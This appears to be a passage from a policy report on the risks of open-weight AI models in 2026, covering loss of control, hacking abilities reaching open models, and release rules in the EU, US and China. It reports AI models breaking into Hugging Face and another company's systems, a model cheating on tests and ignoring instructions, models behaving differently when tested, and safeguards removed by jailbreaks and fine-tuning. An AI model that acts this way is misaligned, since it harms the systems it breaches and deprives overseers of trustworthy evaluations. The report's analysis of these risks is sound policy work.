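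Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio warn against relying on beginners' lack of skill, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills. By contrast, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of AI users to finish the core tasks if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models, though most of the forecasters had misjudged the first trial.

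Repeating the study would be worth the cost, especially with more participants, including some with laboratory training. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, so even a clear result would have shown the danger of AI in general rather than the extra danger of publishing weights. To measure that extra danger, a new study would also need a group using closed models with their normal safeguards on.

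### Loss of control

An AI system might also do harm without anyone intending it. In a loss of control, a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues, who work for the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, left this danger out of their list of risks that open release makes worse. They see "no substantial evidence" that the danger is greater for open models than for closed ones, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models, so it has an interest in this judgment.

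Amodei, whose company has the opposite interest, disagrees and says open models may carry a higher risk of several dangers, including serious alignment problems. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies building on an open model inherit its flaws, which may include an ability to evade monitoring. Tse and colleagues themselves describe almost the same problem, but classify it as a risk of accidents.

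Tse and colleagues' position has some merit. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, and open weights let many more researchers look for signs that a model might misbehave. But if thousands of people had been running copies of those models, each would have had to learn of the problem and agree to stop.

Open release could plausibly make a loss of control worse, but hardly anyone has tried to measure this. Kapoor and colleagues set AI takeover aside as speculative, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the usual baseline, the risk without AI, does not exist for this danger. Researchers could still compare open and closed models directly. For example, they could count how many of the companies using an open model install the new version after its developer corrects a fault, and how long they take.

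## What happened in 2026 when restricted hacking abilities reached open models?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. By the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good at one of the most dangerous parts of hacking. These events were the first real test of the precautionary and permissive approaches on a capable language model. Some advocates of precaution had warned of disaster if the ability spread, and some advocates of permissive release had argued that restricting it was pointless. By early December the evidence did not clearly support either view.

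### A head start for defenders

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Until the spring of 2026, language models were much better at finding flaws than at building exploits. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

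Claude Mythos Preview did far better at the same task. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic expected this ability to spread soon and warned that the results "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

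Some sceptics suspected that Mythos's hacking abilities were overhyped. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own AI system did better in several tests. These objections apply mainly to finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, and that some early comparisons hid this because their tests were too easy to show differences between the best models.

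### The suspension and GLM-5.2

In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and released Mythos 5, the same model without its safeguards on hacking, to vetted organisations. On 12 June it shut off both for nearly three weeks because new export controls barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Masnick and Gellis (2026) of the technology site Techdirt, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about it.

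On 16 June, four days after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at working as an agent and cost about half as much to run. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, found that it was clearly worse than those two models at hacking, and about as good as the older Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) still rated it as probably the best open-weight model at the time.

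People drew opposite conclusions from the two events. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, feared that a government willing to suspend Anthropic's models might ban open ones next. That same month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep these abilities from attackers.

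Joshua Saxe generally expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, but GLM-5.2 alarmed him because its open weights could be run privately, rather than because of the model's skill. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents on their own machines, where no provider could watch them.

Uren's conclusion was premature in June, because GLM-5.2 could not yet do what Mythos Preview did. But the suspension was still a poor precaution, because it took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who were using it to repair software, and it did nothing to stop attackers from downloading GLM-5.2.

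### Four to seven months

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of how far open models trailed closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model that was five months older.

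The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated network. The main test had 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

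Open models were also cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both always solved. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker with $1,000 could afford 21 runs instead of 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run but did not get as far. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. The institute's real costs may have differed because it ran the open models on other companies' machines.

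The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-defended company. But the institute did not try to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the lag was no basis for predicting whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview made in April.

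### Z.ai waits two weeks

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to hack by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access during the delay. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people used the model after release. It then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

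*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best models for hacking and have set no date for lifting the requirement. Z.ai accepted the principle that defenders should go first, but the head start it gave them was much shorter than the 52 days that manufacturers took, on average, to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021. A partner that found a serious flaw on the first day of the delay would probably still have been waiting for a fix when Z.ai released the weights.

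Moonshot also promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after announcing the model in October. On the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), co-host Florian Brand points out that such a delay gives the developer a few weeks in which nobody else can sell access to its model. A short delay can therefore be good for business whether or not it helps defenders.

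### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview compared

ExploitBench measures how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code.

| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's customers | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's customers | 40.7% | CAISI |
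| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, after the two-week delay | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted defenders | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 78.0% | Z.ai |

CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models for its tests, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than CAISI did. Z.ai and CAISI may also have run the test differently. But GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview in another comparison. In 410 attempts each to build an exploit, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference small enough to be chance. Even a 12% success rate is useful to an attacker, because attempts are cheap. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 72% chance of producing at least one exploit.

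If GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, it took a little under five months, near the short end of the range AISI had measured. It had not caught up with Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5. Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead at finding flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%. But in a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

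Other testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open models. On 17 September CAISI rated it the best open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly ignored its instructions in separate tests.

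Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 gives malicious people significantly more hacking ability, but acknowledged that the model can also help defenders.

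Anthropic stands to gain commercially if people distrust open models, but CAISI does not, and CAISI's July tests support the main point about safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits without mentioning a crime. Anthropic's comparison also matters less than it seems to, because a person with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. By October, people who did not want to do this themselves could use Abliteration.ai, a service that offers models with their refusals already removed.

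### Lambert's two essays

Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that the alarm over Mythos had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that such a leak would have caused more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing dangers rather than created a new kind. He also noted that the people who warned about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction.

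This was a fair challenge, but five or six weeks without a disaster were a short test of it. Suppose publishing GLM-5.3 led to disasters at random, averaging one a month. The chance of seeing none in the roughly 39 days between the release and Lambert's essay would be about 28%. If the average were one a year, the chance would be about 90%. Those weeks were therefore some evidence against frequent disasters but almost none against rare ones. Attackers may also need months to build a new model into their operations.

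Later that month researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws that people began calling "Black October". One, PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Others affected GitLab, a service where companies store their code. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to language models, reported a security incident on 21 October. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. Security teams responding to these emergencies were struggling to keep up.

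The next day, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by his first essay but admits that he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what is coming, which he describes as an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gives more credit to those who predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He considers cryptocurrency thefts a poor sign of new harm, because that industry has always had them, and he sees overworked emergency staff as a sign that the system is responding.

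### What part did open models play?

None of this shows that open models caused the trouble in October. A disclosure usually means that someone reported a flaw so that the maker could repair it, and closed models can find the same flaws. The best evidence about GLM-5.3 is an experiment Lambert describes, in which Epoch AI staff used the model to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. That is a serious ability, but Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal would still have had to attract victims to the site.

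The lack of evidence is also partly a result of openness. Anthropic could publish detailed accounts of criminals and spies using Claude because it could see what they did with it. Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, and a victim who studies an attack may find nothing to identify the model behind it. The public record might look much the same even if open models were responsible for a large share of attacks. The absence of public evidence, which Lambert treated as reassuring in his first essay, is therefore less reassuring for open models than for closed ones.

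### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The clearest change in 2026 was the rise in known security flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November report by the French technology site Clubic, put the total at more than 100,000 by the middle of that month. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

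The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but the total number recorded was much larger in 2026. If the share applies to each year's total, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The 2026 figure may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws that researchers disclosed in the autumn. These numbers fit Chmura's April prediction that attackers would make more use of flaws that were public but not yet repaired. However, they do not measure damage, since one exploited flaw can affect a single company or a million computers. They also do not show the kind of sudden jump that would suggest attackers had gained a decisive advantage.

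Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By September, defenders in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic also keeps a public list of flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck's critical review of that list counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4% (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November). If all 217 repairs came in the seven months after April, the rest would take about 13 years at the same pace. The list may leave out repairs that nobody reported back, so the true rate could be higher.

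Large companies did better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft employs engineers who can turn reports into repairs, and it can send those repairs to customers automatically. But volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other products depend on, and a volunteer with a few free evenings a week can make only limited use of a thousand reports, even accurate ones.

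### Was the head start used?

Defenders used the head start of nearly five months to find flaws but did not finish repairing most of them. Manufacturers usually need less than two months to fix a flaw, but five months was too short to fix thousands. Anthropic had widened access to a powerful tool for finding flaws much faster than anyone added people who could repair them. Giving maintainers money and engineers might have done more good than another month of secrecy.

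The head start also reached only some defenders. Hugging Face, for example, had no special access to OpenAI's models when it was attacked in July, and a hospital or a small software company would have had none either.

Even so, the delay helped defenders, who had until the end of August to repair flaws before anyone could download a model as good as GLM-5.3 at exploiting them. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had the model before defenders had repaired anything. Lambert may be right that the world would have coped, but nobody can check, and the growing number of unrepaired flaws suggests that coping would have been harder.

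### Which predictions held up?

Anthropic correctly predicted that the ability would spread quickly and that another developer would release it with weak safeguards. The warnings of disaster have not come true so far. This may be partly because they persuaded companies and governments to prepare, but the lack of a disaster is not evidence that the warnings were right. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in April that a model like Mythos in attackers' hands would mean "chaos". Lambert considers that one of the more reasonable warnings, and thinks the chaos has been confined to organisations that run large digital products.

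On the permissive side, Uren was early but correct that restricting one American model could not keep the ability from attackers for long. The restriction still had some value, since defenders could use the delay. The argument that governments should wait for demonstrated harm held up less well, because if anyone traces a serious attack to GLM-5.3, the finding will come too late to affect that release.

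Lambert now argues that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 supports this, as does Epoch AI's use of GLM-5.3 to find a dangerous flaw in Firefox. But the claim remains untested, because nobody has compared the number of flaws defenders found with open models to the number attackers exploited with them.

Meanwhile, closed models have moved ahead again. On 1 December AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so. The tests had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access at the start. But AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately left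 a way in. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. If open models stay four to seven months behind, people will be able to download a model with this ability in the first half of 2027, when many of the flaws found in 2026 may still be unfixed.

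## What rules lie between free release and prohibition?

Developers and governments have several options between publishing a model's weights immediately and banning their publication. They can widen access in steps, vet users, require tests, keep open models lagging behind closed ones, or make developers pay for harm. By December 2026 the European Union, the United States and China had all adopted or proposed rules of this kind, but with different targets. The American review of new models covers closed models but reportedly not open ones, while China's draft export rules apply to weights but not hosted services.

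### GPT-2 and release in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any text for several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only a small version, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

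OpenAI used the nine months to study the model. It shared the larger versions with outside researchers, some of whom showed that extremists could fine-tune them to write propaganda. In another study, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. When OpenAI published the largest version, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

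Despite the delay, two young graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version in August, trained with about $50,000 of computing. Nobody is known to have done serious harm with either copy, so the episode does not show that waiting prevented anything, and many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. But it does show that a developer can use a delay to gather evidence, in this case credibility scores suggesting that releasing the largest version would add little risk.

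Staged release depends on people learning something at each step about the risks of the next. It fails if a dangerous ability appears only in the final version, or if a rival publishes first. Training a leading model now costs far more than $50,000, but several companies have comparable models, so a long delay can lose a developer customers without slowing attackers much. Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 lasted two weeks. Staged release also makes everyone outside the chosen group of testers wait. A timetable fixed in advance is a weaker precaution than a rule that stops the next step if results are bad.

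### Access for vetted users

A developer can let approved people use a model on its own service or, at greater risk, send them the weights. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Suppose that a developer approves 200 recipients and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is

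1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

Vetting works better for hosted models, though the developer must still be able to tell a security researcher from a criminal posing as one. Applicants have to prove that they deserve access, which is easy for a large bank and hard for a volunteer who maintains free software. Deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would help applicants, but faster approvals would probably let in more criminals too.

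### Tests and thresholds

Under a threshold rule, a developer tests a model before release and publishes the weights only if its dangerous abilities fall below a set level. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose several tiers of access, with full release only when the developer supplies credible evidence that people can manage the risks.

Few developers do so now. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four standards it checked, and most met none. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute. Meta published its most advanced open models of early 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues point out.

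A threshold is reliable only if its tests are, and Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently outside them. The cost of testing falls hardest on small developers, unless the rule exempts models too weak to be dangerous.

### Staying behind closed models

A simpler rule would let developers publish weights only if closed models had the same abilities some months earlier. In 2025, AI Frontiers described an unspoken consensus that was roughly the same. Nobody has to measure the danger in absolute terms, because the rule relies on it appearing first in closed models and on defenders using the delay to prepare.

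The weakness of requiring open models to lag behind closed ones is that the permitted level of ability keeps rising. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a four-month lag rule would have allowed GLM-5.3's release. The lag also varies by ability. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day on a leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. Open models were still months behind at hacking, so the rule would have to specify which abilities count. Companies that build products on open weights would bear most of the burden.

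### Safeguards that survive modification

If developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, much of the case against publishing weights would disappear. Ordinary refusals fall far short of this. Tse and colleagues report that training on a few harmful examples can undo them, and that an attacker can get the model to write the examples. "Unlearning" methods, which try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, often only hide it. Researchers have defeated some of the best of these methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

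Removing dangerous material before training works better, because a model cannot easily recover what it never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and worse on narrow topics or on tendencies such as rudeness. The results also depend on how the filtering is done, since OpenAI's proved ineffective in GPT-OSS.

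This approach works only if developers can identify the text that produces a dangerous ability. They may be able to do that for virology, but in computer security the same knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. Filtering also burdens honest biologists, who get a model that lacks knowledge of their subject. An attacker can get round the filter by giving the model the missing papers or, at greater expense, by training it on them. Casper and colleagues think that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make this too much trouble for most people.

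### A framework from an open developer

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, published a detailed method for deciding when to release weights. It has four dimensions:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the law and any oversight. For open weights it could be a hospital, a bank or a criminal's own computer.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to an AI company. These groups help one another, since a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users.
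- The enabling capability is what the model can do towards a particular harm. For open weights, testers should measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in two years if defences improve.

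Open weights need a wider margin of safety because the developer cannot add protection later. Suppose that a government would tolerate a hosted model able to complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, because filters and account bans stop three attempts in four. Users then succeed about 10% of the time. An open model has no such protection, so it creates the same risk with a score of only 10%. If an attacker could add four points by fine-tuning, the model should score no more than 6% when tested as released. (These numbers are illustrative, and the framework has no numerical formula of this kind.)

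The result places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, but only if the risk would be acceptable even with the safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages, restrict it to vetted users, or offer it as a hosted service while studying the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Developers should also repeat tests after any important change and check from time to time whether small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

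Z.ai's part in writing this matters because it makes some of the most capable open models. Critics can dismiss Anthropic's warnings about open weights as attacks on its competitors, but Z.ai has the opposite interest, and it now accepts in writing that open models need lower thresholds than closed ones and that developers should sometimes withhold weights. Z.ai is also Chinese, which makes it harder to see these ideas as an American attempt to hold back China.

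But the framework is voluntary, and the company that wants to publish would make the judgments. Tse and colleagues present the delay of GLM-5.3 as a good example without stating which zone the model belonged to. It seems unlikely to have been green, since testers easily got past its safeguards. If it was yellow, a two-week delay before full publication was hardly a restriction. Resilience is also difficult to apply to model weights that become available everywhere at once. Large banks may be ready for a new hacking tool when small hospitals are not, and a developer cannot publish the weights only to people in well-defended places.

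### Payment after the harm

Legislatures could let developers publish what they like and make them pay for any harm that results. Shavell described limits of liability, such as harm that victims cannot trace. These limits are more serious for open models than for closed ones, because the developer has no record of how people used the weights and somebody else may have altered them. Tse and colleagues treat it as unsettled who is responsible for a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes.

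A new EU directive on defective products, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a free model into a paid product can be liable for the result. Courts may have to decide whether a developer that gives away weights to attract customers is acting commercially, and whether a model is defective because a criminal could remove its refusals.

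Strict liability for everything users do would bankrupt small developers, while a rich company could treat damages as a cost of business. Licence terms offer little extra protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

### Licences to export

An export rule requires a company to get permission before it sends an item abroad. It rests on the assumption that the company still controls the item and that foreigners cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

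In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Published weights were exempt. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the exemption gave countries facing American restrictions a reason to turn to open models, which is the opposite of what someone worried about irreversible release would want. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, had warned beforehand that officials might end up moving the problems the rule addressed instead of solving them.

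According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the controls that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 were the first to treat a frontier model itself, rather than the chips behind it, as a controlled item. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Requiring a licence to publish weights would avoid that problem, but courts have not settled whether weights are speech, so the requirement might violate the right to free speech.

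### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not ban publishing weights. It exempts developers of free and open models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, they must make the weights public under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion weights and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took roughly

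6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the line. Llama 3.1 405B, with nearly six times as many weights and about as much text, took almost 4 × 10²⁵ and is above it.

Developers above the threshold must evaluate the model, test it against attackers, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release and clear warnings to users, because nobody can monitor downloaded copies. Someone who substantially modifies a model can take on a developer's duties for the modified version.

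These rules require a developer to produce evidence about a model's dangers if the model is above the threshold, but they don't require approval before release. The threshold is a rough guide, since better training methods can give a model below it a dangerous ability. The European Commission can also designate such models individually. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights are open, a recall can stop the developer from distributing more copies but cannot retrieve those already downloaded.

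### The United States

In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open weights instead of restricting them. The government would gather evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks became serious enough. The agency acknowledged that open models could help hostile countries' armed forces and weaken American controls on chips. Monitoring became harder in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and called the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer".

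The hacking abilities of 2026's models changed this course only for closed models. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that Trump signed an order in June letting the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. In August the White House told companies how the review would work. It would be voluntary and cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might later review open models if those made a breakthrough. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Outsiders cannot check the details because the White House did not publish the framework, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

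*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that exempting open-weight models from the review makes no sense. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, broke into another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. Publishing the weights would not make the successor less likely to do the same. MacCarthy is right, and the argument is stronger because published weights cannot be recalled, so a test before release is the last one that can prevent a danger from spreading.

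People can remove the safeguards from open models, which is a reason not to rely on tests of those safeguards. The common objection that this makes all testing pointless does not apply to tests of what the models can do without safeguards.

Some officials wanted to go much further and ban American companies from using Chinese open models. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the United States, says the proposal was based on claims that Chinese developers built their models on stolen American technology and that the models threaten national security. Opponents replied that a ban would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings published an argument that the greatest threat to American leadership in AI would be policies that held back the country's own open models.

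*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither imposed a general ban nor put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist. Narrower measures were in place instead, including limits on what public bodies may buy and technical defences against copying closed models' answers. American policy on open-weight models therefore remains permissive, with no duty to test them before release.

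### China

China's leaders support open models but want to control the most sensitive ones. On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS.

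Open weights serve the Chinese government's own purposes. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies China, explains that they let Chinese officials, banks and armed forces run models offline on secret data, and help make up for a shortage of computing power. It expects a tiered system in which developers publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones within China.

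AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese draft of 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls, including models that contain restricted technology when a company deploys them abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export, that open-source exports would get simpler licences, and that anything already public would be exempt. The draft would prohibit a few exports, such as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November.

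The draft combines the precautionary and permissive approaches, since a developer needs permission only for listed technology. Because it exempts whatever is already public, it also gives a developer with a finished model a reason to publish it before the rules become final.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October analysis by Vivek Chilukuri, interprets the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. It examines what this would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on a foreign power. Governments and companies that chose Chinese weights to avoid depending on American companies would still depend on China for the next version. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke takes a similar view: Beijing isn't stopping open releases now but is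 making clear that it can. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that people have predicted a Chinese crackdown since January 2025, but the open releases have continued.

### Who has to supply the evidence?

| Rule | Who bears the burden of proof? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer waits without proof of harm, but the next step usually goes ahead unless someone finds a problem | Mixed |
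| Access for vetted users | The applicant | Precautionary |
| Tests and thresholds | The developer, for models powerful enough to need testing | Mixed |
| Staying behind closed models | Nobody, if closed models had the ability first | Mixed |
| Durable safeguards as a condition of release | The developer | Precautionary |
| Export licences | The exporter, but often not for published technology | Mixed |
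| Liability | The victim, after the harm | Permissive |
| EU AI Act | The developer, above the line for systemic risk | Mixed |
| American review | Nobody, for open models | Permissive |
| China's draft | The exporter of listed technology | Mixed |

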